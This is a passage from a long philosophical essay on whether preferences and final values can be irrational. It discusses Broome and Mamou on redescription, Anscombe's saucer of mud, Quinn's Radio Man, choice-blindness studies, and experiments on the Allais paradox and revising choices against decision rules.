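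Broome could reply that the moderate Humean now has to allow any pattern of choices, since there is always some possible set of concerns that would make it consistent. That is true, so we can't show that someone is irrational just by listing her choices. We also have to know what she cares about. But the two positions still differ, because an extreme Humean wouldn't criticise the coffee drinker even if we knew what she cared about.

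### Mamou and the missing description

Mamou thinks Broome's argument fails at step 6. When decision theorists assess someone's preferences, he says, they assume they already have a description of everything relevant that she cares about. In a typical textbook problem, a person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and the only outcomes are sums of money. This assumes she gets no pleasure from the colour itself. If she did, the description would have to include it.

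Maurice therefore can't say both that his options are home, Rome and mountaineering and that there are two ways of staying at home. At most one of these descriptions includes everything he cares about. If it is the shorter one, his preferences are circular and he is irrational, but if it is the longer one, they aren't circular. Decision theorists can assess Maurice on either description, but they have no method for discovering which is right. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of how to represent decisions should settle this, and that a moderate Humean needn't take a position on it, because moderate Humeanism is only about preferences over outcomes already described.

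His point applies to an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most took the chance. The two choices offer the same numbers of survivors with the same probabilities, so economists usually call these answers inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes the participants cared only about how many people lived and died, and not, for instance, about whether they were saving people or letting them die.

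Mamou is probably right that we have to know what someone cares about before we can accuse her of inconsistency. But Broome's problem would still arise for any theory of representation. If the theory counts whatever Herb says he cares about, transitivity will hardly ever rule anything out. If it doesn't, someone has to explain why his hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen doesn't count, and this looks like the kind of claim Humeans reject. Mamou concedes that his reply leaves room for an argument against Humeans at this earlier stage, and he aims only to show that the formal theory of decisions doesn't refute them by itself.

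Filipović suggests giving up redescription. He would say that Maurice's preferences really are circular, and that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not in others. He could then criticise Herb as an investor without criticising people who choose small apples out of politeness. But he would still have to say which areas require transitivity, and it is hard to see how he could do that without deciding when it makes sense to care about the options one has turned down.

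### What should Maurice give up?

Suppose that Maurice can't defend himself. He admits that he doesn't mind looking like a coward, that there is only one way of staying at home as far as he is concerned, and that his preferences go in a circle. He can get rid of the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences:

- If he decides that he prefers home to mountaineering, his ranking is home, Rome, mountaineering.
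- If he decides that he prefers Rome to home, it is Rome, mountaineering, home.
- If he decides that he prefers mountaineering to Rome, it is mountaineering, home, Rome.

Each holiday comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. All three rankings are equally consistent, and adopting any of them would stop the money pump, so neither consideration favours one ranking over the others. Similarly, Verdejo's principle about contradictory desires implies that Theresa shouldn't want Britain both to leave and to remain, but it doesn't imply which desire she should give up.

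When a person finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other, she can look for evidence about which is false. An objectivist about reasons thinks we can do something similar with preferences, and would tell Maurice to consider what is actually good about Rome and about mountains. A Humean can only tell him to consider the other things he wants. These may settle the matter. If he values his health or is short of money, for example, one of the rankings might suit him much better than the others. But if they don't settle it, then on the Humean view all three rankings are equally good.

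So the fact that someone's preferences are inconsistent doesn't show that he should give up the one that seems odd. Suppose the grass counter discovered that he preferred counting to mathematics, mathematics to sleep, and sleep to counting. His friends might hope that he would resolve the inconsistency by counting less, but he could also become perfectly consistent by putting counting first.

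## What does it show if we cannot understand why someone wants something?

If the grass counter made his preferences consistent, his friends would find him just as puzzling, and they might still call him irrational for that reason alone. The other stock example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a person wants a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having it. Suppose she just wants the mud and doesn't intend to plant anything in it or have it analysed.

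### Scarlet and her mud

In 1971 Richard Norman used Anscombe's example of a woman who wants a saucer of mud to link unintelligible wants with irrational ones. He wrote that wanting just a saucer of mud is unintelligible, but that we could understand someone who wanted the feeling of possessing something, or who would enjoy the smell. He added that one could also call the first sort of want "irrational" and the second "rational". The woman doesn't supply a "desirability characterisation", a description of the mud that tells us what is desirable about it. Norman thought that once she supplied one, her reason for getting the mud would be that it fitted the description, and her wanting it would no longer be part of the explanation.

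Hubin calls the woman Scarlet and asks what we fail to understand. At first we may not even know what would satisfy her. If she thinks that owning mud confers honour, she needs to own it but not to hold it. If she thinks that mud protects people from poltergeists, she needs to hold it but need not own it. Asking what she wants it for is a good way to find out, which may be why we expect her to have an answer, but we could find out in other ways. Suppose we learn that she wants to keep this mud with her always, for no further purpose. We then know exactly what she wants, and we are still puzzled. We may wonder how she came to want it. But we can understand what someone asserts without knowing what led her to assert it, and Hubin thinks the same is true of desires.

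Hubin says we still lack sympathetic understanding. We would have it if Scarlet told us that the mud came from Tara and reminded her of her land, because we would then see what part the mud played in her life. He adds that we are failing to understand the person rather than the desire. In his view, she has a reason to hold the mud whether or not anyone sympathises.

Hubin is surely right that Scarlet's reasons don't depend on her audience. If a thousand people became fond of mud tomorrow, her reasons would be the same as they are today. Norman could accept this and still say that Scarlet has no reason to want the mud because there is nothing good about having it, and that we are puzzled because we can see this. But then our puzzlement is only evidence for his claim, and how good the evidence is depends on how well we can see what is good about things. We may be missing something, as people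 often are when they hear only noise in an unfamiliar kind of music.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Other philosophers call this character Radio Man. Quinn couldn't see how such a state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He wrote that the state might help explain why he turns one on, but "it does not make the act sensible".

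Quinn argues against the theory that to desire something is just to be disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most widely held theory of desire. According to the theory, Radio Man wants radios to be on. If Quinn is right that Radio Man has no reason to turn them on, then either some desires give no reason, which Hubin denies, or the theory is wrong about what a desire is.

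Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, think the theory is wrong. Radio Man will go into a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives, so his behaviour isn't a mere reflex. Yet he never feels drawn to turning them on. Smithies and Weiss imagine him reflecting that he doesn't feel like listening to anything, doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and isn't benefiting anybody. They say he could only conclude that he has no reason to do it. They then apply the general principle that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one.

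A defender of the usual theory could say that Radio Man has left his own aim out of his reflections, since he goes to some trouble over radios and presumably knows what he is trying to do. Smithies and Weiss reply that he would have to infer his disposition from watching himself, and that in any case being disposed to do something does not count in favour of doing it. The first reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that he acts intentionally. The second is plausible, but it is close to the verdict they set out to support.

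Smithies and Weiss's explanation of what Radio Man lacks is more useful. They say that if he felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it. Unlike a compulsion, an attraction presents its object in a favourable light. Someone may feel an irresistible urge to vomit, for example, without finding anything appealing about it. They also apply this idea to Donald Davidson's example of a man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. Jonathan Dancy holds that wanting to do something silly does not make it any less silly. Smithies and Weiss answer that the man does have a reason to drink the paint, but a much stronger reason not to, because it will make him ill.

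An outsider may find Scarlet and Radio Man equally baffling, but on this view Scarlet has a reason to get the mud if the thought of it attracts her, even if she can't explain the attraction. Radio Man feels no such attraction, so he has no such reason. Rawls's grass counter has a reason too, because he enjoys counting. Heathwood's version of him desires to count but doesn't enjoy it. If that means he feels drawn to the lawn, he is like Scarlet, but if he merely finds himself walking there every afternoon, he is like Radio Man, and his neighbours couldn't tell which by watching him.

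### Seeing something good in it

Anscombe's view of the mud belongs to a larger theory called the guise of the good. *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her as saying that a person must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the object is good in this way, but what he thinks he sees in it has to be "one of the many forms of good", such as pleasure, honour or health.

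Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, argues that a vague thought that an action is good isn't enough to make it intelligible. He begins with the true story of a man called Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. It struck Dave that he *should* kneel in the road and let it hit him, and he knelt. The car stopped in time. When the driver demanded an explanation, Dave had none, and 25 years later he still had none. He had thought he ought to kneel, but he had no idea what would be good about it.

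Kieran Setiya makes a similar point about a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Hearing that she considers this a reason to drink coffee doesn't help us understand her. Boswell replies that it would help to hear that she thinks drinking coffee *honours* Sophocles. We would still wonder how she came to believe something so odd, but we would know what she was trying to do. Boswell concludes that an action makes sense to the person doing it only if she sees some particular kind of good in it.

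Boswell asks whether people's actions make sense to themselves, but most complaints about strange wants come from other people. Dave fails Boswell's test because his action made no sense even to him. A woman who feels that the mud is beautiful passes it, even if she cannot get anyone else to see the beauty.

Critics doubt that people have to see any good in what they want. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that philosophers have described the earnest agent and ignored those who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". He also points out that young children want things long before they understand that a thing can be worth wanting. Adults presumably teach them that idea by correcting wants they already have. Defenders usually answer that wanting something is a way of regarding it favourably rather than a *judgement* that it is good. Velleman thinks this answer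 concedes too much, because to want something is to regard it as something to be brought about, and he denies that this amounts to evaluating it.

Alex Gregory holds that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021) offers a counterexample. Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of dry cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and give him no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom now believes that the coating is a reason not to eat the cake, and he sees no reason to eat it, but he still feels inclined to. Gregory has said of a similar case, a heroin addict who sees no reason to take the drug, that her craving is a compulsion and not a desire. Shaw suspects that saying the same about Tom would be special pleading, since an inclination to eat cake is a very ordinary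 desire.

Other defenders compare wanting to perception. They say the cake still *looks* good to Tom, just as two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Gregory has a good objection in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*. If you had to bet on the lengths of the lines, it would be rational to go by your measurements and ignore how the lines looked. So if wanting something were only a matter of its looking good, it is hard to see why wanting it should affect what it is rational to do.

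Even if the guise of the good is true, it doesn't help Norman. It implies that someone who sees nothing good in having mud doesn't want it, so she has no desire for him to call irrational. If the theory's critics are right, she may want the mud and see nothing good in it, as Tom does with his cake, but we would need a further argument to show that this is irrational. The theory does allow for mistakes, because people can see a good that isn't there. But to show that Scarlet had made this mistake, we would first have to find out what good she saw in the mud.

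### What to check first

Gregory imagines telling a friend that his constant betting on horses is irrational. The friend replies that he isn't doing it for the money, and that he is running an experiment on how bookmakers treat regular customers. This is the sort of thing puzzlement often indicates, and it would be rash to judge someone before ruling it out. There are five possibilities, in roughly the order one would check them:

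1. **We have misdescribed the want.** Scarlet wants to own the mud, and we thought she wanted to hold it.
2. **It serves a further aim.** The gambler is studying bookmakers.
3. **It rests on a belief that we don't share.** Scarlet is afraid of poltergeists, or the coffee drinker thinks she is honouring Sophocles.
4. **The person is wrong about what he wants.** Boswell imagines Dave discovering, after months of therapy, that he had knelt in the road as a kind of prayer for his father's forgiveness.
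5. **He is simply different from us.** He likes what we don't, as some people like cold showers.

The grass counter's friends could first ask what he regards as success. Perhaps he doesn't care about the totals and just likes giving his complete attention to something small for an hour. In that case his want has been misdescribed, and many people who knit or fish would understand him at once. If he does care about the totals, they could ask whether he uses them for anything. Rawls's suggestion that he counts to avoid people belongs here, or under the fourth heading if he doesn't realise it himself. They could also ask whether he thinks the totals reveal something, such as the health of the soil. If he answers no to every question, they could watch what he does when there is a quiet bench with no grass near it.

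Only the third possibility has to involve irrationality, and in that case it is the belief that is irrational. If none of the first four applies, the friends have learned that the man differs from them, which is the least informative result. It gives them no grounds for judging his values, because they differ from him just as much, and he may be baffled that they follow football.

### The principle of charity

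Davidson and David Lewis gave a more general reason for considering these possibilities before calling anyone irrational. A person's actions fit many accounts of what they want. A man who opens an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that it works, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. We choose the first account because it gives him a sensible desire and a sensible belief. Davidson and Lewis held that we cannot interpret anyone without making such choices, and the rule for making them is called the principle of charity. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson wrote that we try to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards.

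Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives an example similar to Parfit's man and his Tuesdays. We take people to have a basic desire for a long life. We could instead suppose that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The behavior of a man born on a Thursday is unlikely to show which of these desires he has. We ascribe the ordinary desire to him because it is the more reasonable one.

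If this is right, when someone seems to want something bizarre, we should first doubt our interpretation. A translator who finds that everyone in a village wants mud should check whether she has mistranslated the word. The grass counter's friends should likewise suspect that they have missed something before they suspect that something is wrong with what he wants.

Charity has limits. It applies to a person's wants and beliefs as a whole, so it allows exceptions. We can recognise Scarlet's odd want partly because she also wants food, warmth and company, as we do. We might have no idea how to interpret a creature whose wants were *all* like the one for mud. Evidence can also override charity. If the grass counter ignores the quiet bench, turns down a machine that would count for him, and goes out in the rain to finish a lawn, the simplest account is that he wants to count grass. Anyone who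 still insisted that he must want something else would be refusing to believe what he tells them.

We also use the principle to decide which wants to ascribe to people, not which wants are rational. Lewis said that we should represent people as wanting, more or less, what they ought to want, but we could follow this advice simply because most people are fairly similar, so a guess that a stranger is like us will usually be right. A Humean can therefore use the principle without accepting that anybody ought to want anything for its own sake.

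Another difficulty is that Davidson has us interpret others "by our own lights", so two interpreters with different values may each charitably ascribe their own values to the same man.

### Whose values does the true self have?

*Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, reports that people's judgments about someone's "true self" tend to reflect their own moral views. In one study, volunteers read about people whose behaviour had changed, and were more likely to say that the new behaviour reflected the person's true self if the change was for the better. In another, liberals and conservatives disagreed, in line with their moral views, about whose true self had emerged.

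The researchers also described a man named Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals tended to think that his attraction belonged to his true self, and conservatives were less inclined to. To test whether liberals were just identifying the true self with feelings, the researchers used another version in which Mark believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Participants' answers still depended more on whether they approved of the attitude than on whether it was a belief or a feeling. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that people in Colombia, Singapore and Russia also tended to see the true self as good, as did Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

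These results should make us wary of the fourth possibility on the list, although people do sometimes misunderstand their own wants. When a friend says that deep down the grass counter wants companionship, she may be reporting what she thinks he *ought* to want. She could guard against this by saying in advance what would change her mind. If she expects him to count less once he has company, and he makes friends but counts as much as ever, she should give up her theory.

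The experiments don't show that such diagnoses are usually false. Participants read short descriptions of invented people, so there was no fact about Mark's real wants for them to get wrong. A wife who has lived with a man for 30 years has far more evidence, even if her own values still influence her judgement.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Another way to test a want is to ask the person to explain it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) studied how reliable such explanations are. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Volunteers noticed the switch immediately only 13% of the time. The researchers put detection at no more than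 26%, even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed.

The other volunteers explained choices they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so these can't have been their reasons for choosing. Independent raters found their explanations about as confident and detailed as the explanations people gave for their real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

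People might know their serious values better than their preferences between strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and current issues, then secretly reversed the wording of two statements they had answered. When the participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half of all participants argued plainly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

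Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that such mistakes can last. They altered participants' answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers they had accepted as their own. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to argue for the altered answers. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same results.

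People can do better with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with faces, an interviewer helped some of the volunteers carefully describe how they had chosen before handing them the wrong photograph. These volunteers detected the switch 80% of the time. So people aren't generally ignorant of their preferences, but they often don't consult them when asked for a reason.

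Norman and Anscombe wanted Scarlet to tell them what was good about the mud, and she gave no answer. Many people in her position could have made one up on the spot, and it might have had nothing to do with why they wanted the mud. An articulate answer would have made her seem more rational without being much evidence that she was. So her silence is only weak evidence that she is irrational, and it may only mean that she is unwilling to make something up. We would learn more from seeing whether she still wants the mud next month and what she will give up to keep it.

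### What people mean by "rational"

After all this, someone may still want to call the grass counter irrational. Igor Grossmann and colleagues studied how people without philosophical training use the word in *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020). They asked volunteers to describe rational and reasonable people, and analysed how the two words appear in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and books. People associated being rational with abstract thinking and getting the most of what one wants, and being reasonable with fairness and attention to circumstances.

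The researchers also used economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Participants thought a rational player would keep more and a reasonable one would share more. The researchers found similar differences among North Americans and among bankers and street merchants in Pakistan.

By this ordinary standard, the grass counter is rational, since he earns what he needs and spends the rest of his time on what he most wants. He may be unreasonable if he neglects people who depend on him, but Rawls's man doesn't seem to have any dependants. None of the games involved a peculiar final value, so people might still use "irrational" more broadly when they hear about the lawns. A survey of how people use a word also can't settle whether anything is worth wanting. But if a neighbour calls him irrational and would call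 a selfish player in the dictator game rational, she is probably not applying one standard to both, and may only mean that she would hate to spend her afternoons counting grass.

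## What do people do when reasoning conflicts with what they value?

The grass counter's neighbours have not given him an argument he accepts, so he can go on counting without contradicting himself. Other people accept a principle, see that one of their preferences conflicts with it, and still have the preference. To be consistent, they must give up one or the other. Economists have studied this kind of conflict since the 1950s, mostly with gambles. Psychologists have studied something similar in people who insist that an act is wrong after admitting that they can't say why.

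### Two choices between gambles

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing a theory of rational decision. In the best-known version, the first choice is between:

- **A:** $1 million for certain
- **B:** a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

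The second choice is between:

- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing
- **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune for a larger one, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the bigger prize.

Each answer seems sensible, but nobody who maximises expected utility can give both. Let getting nothing have utility 0, $5 million have utility 1, and $1 million have utility *u*. Someone who prefers A to B must have

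*u* > 0.1 + 0.89*u*, and therefore 0.11*u* > 0.1.

Someone who prefers D to C must have 0.1 > 0.11*u*. No value of *u* satisfies both conditions, so the conflict doesn't depend on how much she wants the money.

Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, points out that the second pair of gambles is just the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from each. This is easier to see if we imagine a lottery with 100 tickets:

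| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same on the tickets in the last column, and so do C and D. In the other columns, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Under the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory, when two options have the same result if some event happens, that shared result should not affect which of them a person prefers. Anyone who chooses A over B and D over C violates this principle.

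### Savage corrects himself

Savage had given the common pair of answers himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he admitted that they still appealed to him and explained how he had reconsidered them, using a table like this one with prizes half as large. Within each pair of gambles, his choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, so he need only consider the first 11 tickets. For those, both choices come down to whether he would exchange a certain $1 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Savage found that he would not, so he kept his preference for A and switched from D to C.

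He wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error". He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be in error, but he thought they can be in a subtler sense. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because another $93.85 seems trifling next to the price. Then the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The man still likes radios as much as before, but he has noticed that he was judging the same purchase in two different ways.

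Savage could also have become consistent by switching from A to B. The principle only required him to give up either A or D, and he chose which by consulting another of his preferences. A moderate Humean can accept this as a case of correcting a preference, since Savage didn't need to believe that anything is worth wanting regardless of what people want.

Allais thought that a reasonable person could choose A and D and stand by both. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a guaranteed fortune, whereas someone who takes D and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. If she cares about that difference, the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes for her, just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home, and her answers may be consistent. Heukelom (2014) reports in *A history of the Allais paradox* that Allais and Savage also disagreed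 about what an axiom is. Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute. Savage didn't, so he was not troubled to learn that people, himself included, break the sure-thing principle.

### Asking the person who made the choice

Itzhak Gilboa, a decision theorist, suggested in 2010 that we let people judge their own choices. We would show someone a principle and explain how her choice breaks it. If she then wants to change her choice, it was irrational for her, and if she keeps it, it was not. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that this makes rationality subjective, since the same behaviour can be rational for one person and irrational for another. By Gilboa's test, Savage's original answers were irrational for Savage, but the same answers might be rational for Allais.

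The test avoids the difficulty that Hubin raises for critics of final values, because it applies no standard that the person rejects. It is also very lenient. A person passes whether she keeps her choice because she found a flaw in the explanation or because she couldn't follow it. The man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays would also pass if he listened to the explanation and remained indifferent, though Parfit would say that his continued indifference only shows how irrational he is.

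Kenneth MacCrimmon had tried something similar in the 1960s. He gave business executives choices designed to tempt them into breaking several principles of decision theory, discussed their answers with them, and let them change their minds. The executives often came to accept the principles, and MacCrimmon concluded in 1968 that many of their violations had been mistakes. But they had been talking to an expert on decisions, and some of them may have changed their answers to avoid looking foolish.

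In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their answers, and the Allais pattern was still the most common. But the group was small, and nobody stood to win any money.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 participants broke the principle. After reading Savage's side of the argument, 32 of them switched to following it. But of the other 87, who had initially followed the principle, 33 broke it after reading Allais's side, 31 of them in the way he defended. The share of participants who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after the reading.

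This is a problem for Gilboa's test. A participant who chose A and D might well have wanted to change her answers after hearing from Savage, and one who chose A and C might have wanted to change hers after hearing from Allais. If wanting to change a choice after hearing one analysis makes it irrational, then both patterns may be irrational for some people. A better version of the test would give people the best arguments on both sides and wait until their answers stopped changing. But we would have to decide which arguments are best, and a critic and a defender of the grass counter would choose different ones.

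### People who endorse a rule and then break it

The participants in these experiments heard an argument only after they had chosen, so we can't tell whether they had ever accepted the principle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the principles first. They showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between gambles, with coloured circles standing for the gambles. Participants could either adopt a rule, which might later determine a choice that affected their pay, or make that choice themselves.

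About 85% of participants adopted any given rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is the rule that if you prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, you should choose the third over the first. Only about 10% adopted these opposite rules.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, and those who had adopted a rule broke it at least as often as those who had not. When someone had broken a rule she adopted, the computer showed the rule and her choices side by side, in neutral language. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows what people did.

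| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

People who choose A and D break branch independence, the rule that changing a result shared by two gambles should not change which one you prefer. Under independence, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that what you get otherwise is the same in both cases.

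When people resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six rules, they changed the choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of these choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The evidence is stronger for some rules than for others. People usually changed their choices to follow transitivity, but in nearly half of the conflicts over independence they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

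Some participants may have kept both the rule and the choice that broke it because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although the difference could be due to chance. In another version, where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Others may have kept both deliberately, since a person can think a rule is good in general and still want to make an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck allow that such a person need not give up either one.

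### Did they see a mistake, or go along with the experimenter?

People who change their answers in an experiment may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by having participants endorse the rules themselves, so that anyone who revised her choices was following a rule she had endorsed. If people simply obeyed any rule they were shown, they should also have obeyed the opposite rules. But in the laboratory, people who had broken an opposite rule dropped it more often than they changed their choices to fit it.

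But a second experiment, which tested only independence and its opposite on 500 people online, was less reassuring. When people adopted independence and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, which almost nobody would defend, the figures were 31% and 22%. So people changed their choices to fit a bad rule as often as they did to fit a good one. Far fewer people had adopted the bad rule, and those who had may have been confused or inattentive. Still, when someone changes her choices to fit a rule, that alone is not good evidence that she has understood what was wrong with them.

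Participants in the online experiment also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop that rule, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. One might have expected the high scorers to be the ones who corrected their choices. Perhaps the low scorers had made more careless choices and so had more to correct, or perhaps the high scorers were more willing to decide that a rule they had approved in the abstract was wrong.

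Deference to the experimenter can't explain all of these results. In Osnabrück, Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who read it and Allais's persuaded 36%. If participants had only wanted to please the experimenter, the two arguments should have been equally persuasive. Herweg and colleagues also describe studies in which people could revisit their earlier choices without hearing any argument, and the choices still tended to become more consistent with expected utility theory.

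### A different count of mistakes

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive. Any rule looks sensible next to its absurd opposite, and participants couldn't see from the way the gambles were displayed why someone might want to break one. In their own experiment at the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants reconsider everything, whether or not they had broken a rule.

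They also showed what each gamble would pay in the same circumstances, so that participants could see what they might regret. In one of their problems, a computer draws a number that decides which column applies:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better if we consider only the prizes and probabilities. But a person who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with the same chances but prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of participants chose the second gamble. Yet when Herweg and colleagues showed 112 other people a plain list of each gamble's prizes and probabilities, none chose the worse gamble. The first display might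 confuse people. People might also care about regret, and have nothing to regret when they see only the plain list.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases fell clearly into one group or the other, and roughly 70% of these were intentional. For branch independence, the rule at stake in Allais's choices, about 91% were intentional.

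These figures differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because the two teams counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had first adopted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never accepted the rule, and only 40% of their participants accepted branch independence at the start, compared with 82% in Ohio. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who hadn't accepted a rule, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 43% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence.

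A person who keeps breaking a rule she never accepted may be reasonable, but her reasoning doesn't conflict with her preferences. The smaller group, who accepted a rule but broke it, did face this conflict. For rules such as transitivity, they more often changed their choices to fit the rule, but for branch independence they were at least as likely to decide that they had been wrong to accept it.

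None of this bears directly on final values. Most people want money for what it buys, so a choice between gambles is usually a choice of means, as was the car buyer's decision about the radio. Nobody in Ohio or Bonn had to decide whether to give up something they had built their life around. A few participants may have wanted to avoid regret, or to be certain of something, for its own sake, and this may be why they refused to change their minds, but the researchers didn't ask them about it.

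### What reasoning can and cannot remove

Savage described his revision as though reasoning had led him from inconsistent preferences to consistent ones. Broome thinks we need to explain how people get from knowing what rationality requires to satisfying it. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) formalized Broome's account of reasoning and proved results about how far reasoning can help people satisfy the requirements of rationality.

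In their model, a person's mind at a given time is a set of attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or preferring Rome to the mountains. Reasoning is a conscious process in which she brings some of these attitudes to mind and, following a rule, forms a new one. For example, she intends to stay dry and believes that this means carrying an umbrella, so she forms the intention to carry an umbrella. Dietrich and colleagues sort the requirements of rationality into three types:

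- **Closedness requirements** say that if you have certain attitudes, you must also have a further one. Transitivity is of this type, and so is the requirement to intend the means you believe necessary to your ends.
- **Consistency requirements** say that you must not have certain attitudes together, such as believing something and also believing its opposite.
- **Completeness requirements** say that you must have at least one attitude from a certain group. For any two options, for instance, you must either prefer one of them or be indifferent.

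They argue that reasoning can achieve closedness, but not consistency or completeness. If reasoning only produces new attitudes from old ones, it can't achieve consistency by removing attitudes that conflict.

Maurice, for example, prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so by reasoning transitively he can come to prefer home to mountaineering. But he already prefers mountaineering to home, and the reasoning doesn't remove that preference, so he now prefers each to the other. If he keeps reasoning this way, he will end up preferring every holiday to every other, which satisfies transitivity but leaves him worse off than when he started.

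In the same way, Savage could reason from his refusal to exchange a sure million to a preference for C over D, but he needed something else to stop preferring D. He may have set aside his first reactions before he began, so that reasoning only had to supply new preferences. Other people may find that the old preference fades once they notice the conflict. In this model, that fading is a psychological process that happens to them, not reasoning.

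One could object that this definition of reasoning is too narrow. Someone who gives up a belief because she discovers it conflicts with another seems to be reasoning, even though she gains no new belief. Dietrich and colleagues leave open how far their negative results reveal gaps in Broome's theory and how far they reveal a fault in the usual picture of rational choice. But if the model is even roughly right, people who keep a preference after accepting an argument against it haven't necessarily reasoned badly, since they may have drawn every conclusion they should have.

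### "I know it's wrong, but I can't tell you why"

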